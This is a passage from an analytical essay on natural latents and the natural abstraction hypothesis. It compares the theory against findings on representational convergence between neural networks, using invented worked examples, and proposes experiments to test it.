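| Few concepts match in tests (s = 0.2) | 0.2 hidden failures | 8 hidden failures |

The redundancy argument is right if matches usually last, because a guarantee would then prevent very few failures. The number of matches alone doesn't support it. If the share of matches that last, r, stays at 0.6, raising the share of concepts that match, s, from 0.2 to 0.9 increases the hidden failures from 8 to 36 per 100 concepts, so more agreement in ordinary tests makes a guarantee more valuable. If r instead rises with s and equals it, the number of hidden failures is 100 · s · (1 − s), which is greatest when half of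 the concepts match and falls to zero as agreement becomes complete.

Similarity studies mostly measure something like s and provide much less evidence about r. The doctored apples and the medical records show that r can be low in particular cases, but not how high it is on average. It would be useful to know whether r rises as networks become more capable, but a trend in similarity scores on ordinary captions can't establish that.

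The theory adds value only if it exposes failures that ordinary tests miss. If it exposed a share g of them, its contribution would be N · s · (1 − r) · g. For now g is close to zero, because nobody has a practical way to check the conditions for a natural latent in a large network. Even a mature theory might not bring g to 1. In the earlier example of coloured digits, a network that relies on colour would pass the theory's test, as would one that relies on shape. The network that relies on colour fails only when someone changes the relation between colour and digit, and then the probabilities that made the latent natural no longer hold. The theory would be more useful for catching concepts that don't meet the conditions for a natural latent but match in tests because two networks share a design or a dataset.

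A guarantee could also be valuable where there are few hidden failures. Cautious people may refuse to rely on any shared concept because they can't tell the robust ones from the fragile ones. A method that identified even a few robust concepts would let them use those, and the formula above doesn't include that benefit.

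## Which convergence findings would the theory still have to explain?

Besides guaranteeing that future systems will share a concept, a theory of abstraction should help explain the similarities researchers have already found. Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss these findings individually, so the verdicts below are inferences from their definitions and theorems. "Compatible" means that the theory allows the finding but would also have allowed the opposite.

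| Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Image and text networks share broad categories but little fine detail | Prediction, with an added assumption |
| Networks agree more on neighbours than on distances | No prediction |
| A rotation nearly converts one text-embedding model into another | No prediction |
| Similarity grows with capability and may then level off | Compatible |
| Early layers match better than late ones | Compatible |
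| Many features change with the random starting weights | Compatible |
| Untrained networks already resemble one another | No prediction |
| Similarity depends on architecture | Compatible with the theorems, but evidence against the broader hypothesis |

### Broad categories without fine detail

An example with invented numbers shows how natural latents could account for coarse agreement. It is based on the car's pose and model name in Koepke and colleagues.

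Suppose a collection of captioned images covers four equally likely categories of vehicle: cars, lorries, buses and motorbikes. Each image shows the category and one of eight poses. Each caption gives the category and one of eight model names. Poses and names are equally likely, and pose and name are independent given the category. Let X₁ be the image and X₂ its caption.

- The category is redundant, because either the image or the caption reveals it. It also mediates, because once we know the category, the pose tells us nothing about the name. It is therefore a natural latent, and its 2 bits are everything that the image and the caption have in common.
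- The pose is not redundant. The image reveals it, but someone who reads only the caption still has all 3 bits of uncertainty about it.
- The model name is not redundant either, because the image leaves 3 bits of uncertainty about it.

Since a pair of observables has at most one natural latent, apart from relabellings, the theory picks out the category and excludes the details. To derive a similarity score from this, we have to add an assumption about geometry. Suppose each network groups vehicles first by category, then by whichever detail its own data contain. If the full test set has every combination of category, pose and name once, it has 256 pairs.

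| Test set | k | Neighbour overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 pairs, three from each category | 2 | 1 | 0.18 |
| All 256 pairs | 2 | 0 | 0.008 |
| All 256 pairs | 63 | 1 | 0.25 |

In the small set, an item's two nearest neighbours are the only other vehicles in its category, so the two networks' neighbour lists match exactly. In the full set, the nearest neighbours are vehicles in the same pose for the image network and vehicles with the same name for the text network, so the lists never overlap. They match again when k is large enough to include the whole category. Koepke and colleagues found a less extreme version of this pattern in real networks. Shi and colleagues conjecture that overlap at a fixed k falls towards zero whenever one network separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together, as happens here.

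The theorems don't strictly cover similarity between an image network and a text network. They assume that Alice and Bob each have a model of X₁ and X₂ together, but an image network has processed only images and a text network only text. With no observables in common, the two networks can't make the same predictions. CLIP, which learns from images and captions together, comes closer to what the theorems require.

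We could instead divide each kind of data into its own parts. The natural latent over the patches of a car image probably includes the pose as well as the category, because both the front and the back of the car reveal the camera's angle. The natural latent over the paragraphs of an article about one car probably includes the model name as well as the category. This would explain why each network learns details that the other lacks. But no theorem connects the two latents, because they are defined over different observables, so the theory does not imply that both include the category, even though they do in this example.

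Some formal versions of the Platonic representation hypothesis have trouble with the same example. In the version Dhimoila and colleagues state, a hidden state generates every observation, and every network recovers that state up to some transformation. In this example, the hidden state would include the model name, which no image network could recover. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) raises a similar objection to a recent proof that networks of a certain type agree up to a rotation. The proof assumes that every view of a scene determines the state of the world, but captions leave out too much to determine it.

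The more careful version of Huh and colleagues' Platonic hypothesis, in which networks match only as far as their inputs share information, does fit the example. It also fits a study by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues, cited by Koepke and colleagues, in which how closely the networks matched varied with the balance of shared and unique information. Coarse agreement therefore doesn't favour natural latents over this version of the hypothesis, although natural latents define more exactly what the two kinds of data share.

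### Neighbours, distances and linear maps

Two natural latents over the same observables determine each other, but each agent can encode the values in any arrangement. Suppose a natural latent has 1,024 equally likely values, which network A places around a circle in one order and network B places around a circle in a random order. A table of correspondences is enough to convert A's value into B's with no uncertainty, so the two latents are equivalent. Yet with k = 10, the expected neighbour overlap is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098, which is the chance level. A linear connecting layer also couldn't convert one arrangement into the other.

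Two networks could therefore satisfy the theorem perfectly and still look unrelated on every similarity score. So the theory does not explain why networks agree more on neighbours than on distances, why text-embedding models differ by little more than a rotation, or why linear stitching works so often.

Erik and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 with a more extreme example. Some one-to-one functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A variable scrambled by such a function contains all the original information, but in a form nobody could use. In a reply headed *Results don’t discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, Wentworth agreed completely and said the problem had been the main focus of the past month's work. *The Plan − 2025 Update* still lists it as unsolved. According to Wentworth, natural latents reveal a lot about what information a system has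 to pass around, but much less about how to represent it.

Similarity of predictions cannot provide a geometry for the values of an exact natural latent. X₁ alone determines the latent, so no single X₁ is possible under two different values. Any two values therefore predict completely different things, and by this measure a car would be exactly as far from a lorry as from a motorbike.

To explain why dogs are closer to cats than to lorries, the theory would need further latents, such as "animal", defined over other parts of the world. Things that share more of these latents could count as more similar. This would resemble Bangachev and colleagues' model of shared attributes, except that natural latents would provide the list of attributes, which the model assumes. The idea is speculative and leaves open which latents to count.

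Huh and colleagues predict the geometry of contrastive learners' representations from how often things occur together. The prediction is too strong, but researchers can test and correct it.

### Growth with capability

The theorems apply only when networks make exactly equal predictions. They therefore do not imply that latents become more alike as networks become more capable, even though more capable networks should make more similar predictions because they all approach the true probabilities.

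The vehicle example suggests why similarity might rise and then stop rising. With all 256 pairs and k = 7, the expected overlap is 7/255 (about 0.03) before either network has learned anything relevant. When both have learned only the categories, each effectively picks 7 of the 63 other vehicles in the category at random, and the overlap rises to 7/63 (about 0.11). Once the image network also learns poses and the text network learns names, the overlap falls to 0. With k = 63, the overlap rises from about 0.25 to 1 and stays there. Improving the networks can therefore raise their agreement on categories while lowering their agreement on details.

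This fits the levelling off that Koepke and colleagues observed, but it does not confirm natural latents. It depends on the same assumption about geometry, and the theory doesn't specify when a network will have learned all the shared categories.

Wentworth and Lorell's informal argument about bottlenecks suggests that the important variable may be compression, not capability. A commenter under *An Ontology of Representations* describes a small experiment that trained the same network design on a body of text small enough to memorise and on one too large to memorise. On the small one, the network reached 97% training accuracy, but nothing it learned carried over to new texts. On the large one, it reached only 42.75% but learned concepts that also applied to novels it had never processed. A brief comment is weak evidence, but the idea is easy to test.

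### Early and late layers

The theory doesn't include layers, so it can't predict that early layers will be more interchangeable than late ones, as Lenc and Vedaldi found. But in a simple network, where each layer is computed only from the one before it, information theory implies that any information about a natural latent lost at one layer can't reappear in a later one.

An early layer that preserves nearly the whole image is like the lazy Bob who uses X₁ as his latent, because one can still compute almost anything from it. Later layers discard what their task doesn't need, and networks with different tasks may discard different things, which the theorems allow but don't require.

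If natural concepts match best across networks, the natural abstraction hypothesis arguably suggests that late layers should match better than early ones, which is the opposite of the real pattern. Natural abstractions are supposed to summarize what matters far away, and "dog" seems more like such a summary than an edge in one corner of a picture does. A more direct explanation for the real pattern is that edge detectors are near-optimal, as *An Ontology of Representations* emphasizes, while later features depend more on the data and the task.

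Part of the difficulty is that the theory does not fix a scale. Erik and colleagues give the example of a rotating gear, whose speed matters to someone standing a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy. Natural latents work for finite distances, unlike some of Wentworth's earlier results, but someone still has to choose how far apart X₁ and X₂ should be, and depending on that choice, either edges or dogs might be natural.

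### Features that change between training runs

Two dictionaries trained on the same network can share fewer than half their features, and networks trained on the same group learn different parts of the same method. These findings are consistent with the theorem that a pair of observables has at most one natural latent up to relabelling, because a relabelling can mix features together. If "animal" and "large" together form a natural latent, so do the two mixtures of them from the earlier rotated-network example.

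Erik and colleagues pointed out that the mathematics defined the whole abstraction but did not divide it into discrete parts. If the mathematics fixes only the whole, we might expect training runs to find the same region of a representation but divide it along different axes, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for unstable features. According to *The Plan − 2025 Update*, natural latents can identify separate parts to some extent. For example, one can describe a circuit as separate wires and transistors by checking which components of the overall summary are natural over which physical pieces.

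The theorem also applies to only one choice of observables at a time, and there are very many choices. Adragna, who has been studying the assumptions behind the natural abstraction hypothesis, gives the example of a collection of dogs. "Dog" is a natural latent over all of them, but over the subset of grey dogs with three legs, the natural latent is "dog, grey, three legs". Ten dogs have 1,013 subsets with at least two members, and each subset could have a different latent. No system can learn all the latents in a realistic dataset, and Adragna notes that we need a principle for determining which ones it will learn.

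The route that training takes might determine this. A commenter under *The Plan − 2025 Update* argues that real learners search by small local steps, so they mostly find solutions they can build up from useful pieces. The commenter roughly estimates that finding a solution with 1,000 parts would take about e^(1000c) steps, for some constant c, if the parts are useless until all are in place, but about e^(50c) if training can assemble it from pieces of at most 50 parts. Different starting weights could lead to different pieces first. Another commenter, under *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, expects this to matter more in a strategy game such as Age of Empires, where things can be combined in many ways, than in chess.

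These ideas could explain why features vary, but they belong to a theory of learning. A theory of abstraction that lets learners pick any subset of a huge collection is compatible with almost any result.

### Untrained networks and different designs

Usama and Chang found that untrained language models are more alike than trained ones. The theory makes no prediction about untrained networks, because they have no useful model of the data. But the finding is a warning to anyone looking for natural latents, because a random network can preserve nearly all the information in its input. One could therefore recover a natural latent from its activations even though the network has learned nothing.

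Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that the autoencoders often score about as well on language models with random weights as on trained ones. Any search for natural latents therefore needs an untrained network as a control.

Dependence on architecture is a more direct problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the hypothesis covers learners of many designs. According to Erik and colleagues, Wentworth's working guess in 2023 was that it applies to "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures", which would include practically every neural network. If two networks predict the same data equally well but only one uses the natural latent, the claim that both will adopt the same concept would be wrong, even though the theorems still hold.

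Current evidence rarely isolates the effect of architecture. Koepke and colleagues cite Hadgi and colleagues, who found that networks trained only on three-dimensional shapes matched other networks weakly unless the researchers carefully selected part of the representation. They also cite Zhu and colleagues, who found that the match between video and text depends on information about time and on the amount of text available. Differences in the data could explain both results, and the theory predicts that such differences matter.

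### Attempts to find natural latents in trained networks

*Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, an appendix to the 2023 review by Erik and colleagues, quotes Wentworth on two early experiments he had not written up. He and Jeffery Andrade tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, but this "basically did not work". He also looked for a local kind of natural abstraction in an image-generating network, which worked "quite well".

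Later remarks make the second result less impressive. The network was small and trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and the aim was to move any part of the image in any natural way. Wentworth also wrote in the 2023 reply that the MNIST experiments tested information at a distance, not redundancy or minimal latents.

Wentworth's *The Plan − 2024 Update* describes a more ambitious attempt, which he and Lorell made in late 2023 and early 2024. They tried to build an image editor by finding natural latents inside a standard image generator and changing their values. If natural latents match human concepts, these edits should change things that people recognise, such as the position of one person's head. They spent three to four months on it, choosing the quickest method at every step. The editor did not work very well, and they learned so little from the failure that they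 came to regard the project as a major mistake.

This is only weak evidence against the theory, because a rushed method could fail even if the latents existed. But the published accounts of these attempts don't report mediation or redundancy errors for anything found inside a network, so they don't support the theory either.

In *The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth also defends using image networks for this work, arguing that it is easier to get from a pattern in pixels to an object in the world than from a pattern in words. One commenter replied that images are a mess of pixels seen from one angle, while text connects much more naturally to the concepts people understand.

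Erik and colleagues' appendix proposes a more measurable test on MNIST:

1. Train a model that assigns a probability to every image of 784 pixels, then freeze it.
2. Train a function Λ that summarises each image. Make the summary as small as possible while keeping each pixel nearly independent of the others given the summary.
3. Separately, take an image and repeatedly redraw one pixel at a time, using the model's probabilities given all the other pixels. Whatever survives many rounds is redundant.
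4. Check whether the summary and the surviving information agree, and whether people can recognise them.

If the theory is broadly right, both should contain roughly the digit and the style of handwriting. The appendix also lists several problems. The calculation may require too much computation, the summary may encode the digit in a form that nobody can read, and the model may assign high probability to images that don't look like digits.

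The choice of parts could also change the answer. Suppose two particles are always either both on the left or both on the right. Their positions are redundant, because we can tell the side from either one. If we instead describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, we can't tell the side from the distance, so the redundancy is gone. Wentworth replied that physical locality strongly favours some divisions over others, since no ordinary learner would combine distant patches of space into one variable. One reviewer was not convinced, because physicists often find it reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass. Anyone testing a network should therefore choose the parts before looking at the results, and preferably try several choices.

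### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Adragna's list of research questions for the winter of 2025–26 included what it would take to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. The three designs below are suggestions, and each tests a point on which the theory and its rivals differ.

The first experiment varies how much a network has to compress. Each network is trained to predict captions from images, generated like those in the vehicle example, through a channel that can carry a limited number of bits. With 1 bit, a network can at best sort the four categories into two pairs. There are three ways to do this, so if each network's pairing is random, two networks agree a third of the time. With 2 bits, the channel can carry exactly the category. With 5 bits, it also has room for the pose, which doesn't help predict the caption.

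We can measure the match without relying on geometry by calculating how many bits of uncertainty one network's channel leaves about another's. If networks use natural latents because of compression, the match should be best at a channel capacity near 2 bits and worse at 5, because some networks will use the extra capacity to keep parts of the pose and others won't. If large capacity makes networks alike, as Huh and colleagues suggest, the match should improve up to 2 bits and stay high above that. A preference for simple solutions would also keep the match high, because networks would leave out the pose even when they had room for it.

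The second experiment changes the geometry but keeps the natural latents the same. It represents the four categories by abstract symbols that don't resemble one another, and shows contrastive learners a sequence of scenes, each containing two views of one object. Cars usually come just before or after lorries in one version, and just before or after motorbikes in the other. In both versions, the category is the natural latent over the two views.

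The theory of natural latents predicts that one can recover the category from either view in both versions, but it doesn't predict which categories will be neighbours. Huh and colleagues' co-occurrence account predicts that cars will be closest to lorries in the first version and to motorbikes in the second. If similarity comes mainly from the networks' design, the arrangement should be the same in both versions and already visible before training. If the neighbours change as the co-occurrence account predicts, that would support its explanation of the geometry without counting against natural latents, since both could be true.

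The third experiment would use features from existing language models. It would split many passages in half and measure how well each half alone predicts a feature's average strength over the whole passage. A feature for tennis should be easy to infer from either half of a match report, but a feature for abbreviated country names in court citations might appear in only one half. The experiment would then test which features reappear in new dictionaries for the same model and in dictionaries for other models.

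If learners favour natural latents, redundant features should reappear more often than equally common features that are not redundant. If only frequency matters, as Peng and colleagues' theory and Bangachev and colleagues' results suggest, both kinds should reappear equally often. Repeating the test on models with random weights would show how much of any difference comes from the text and the autoencoder.

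Mediation requires a separate test because a single feature can't account for everything that two halves of a passage share. Researchers could start with small groups of features and short passages, and measure how much one half still helps predict the other once the features in the group are known.
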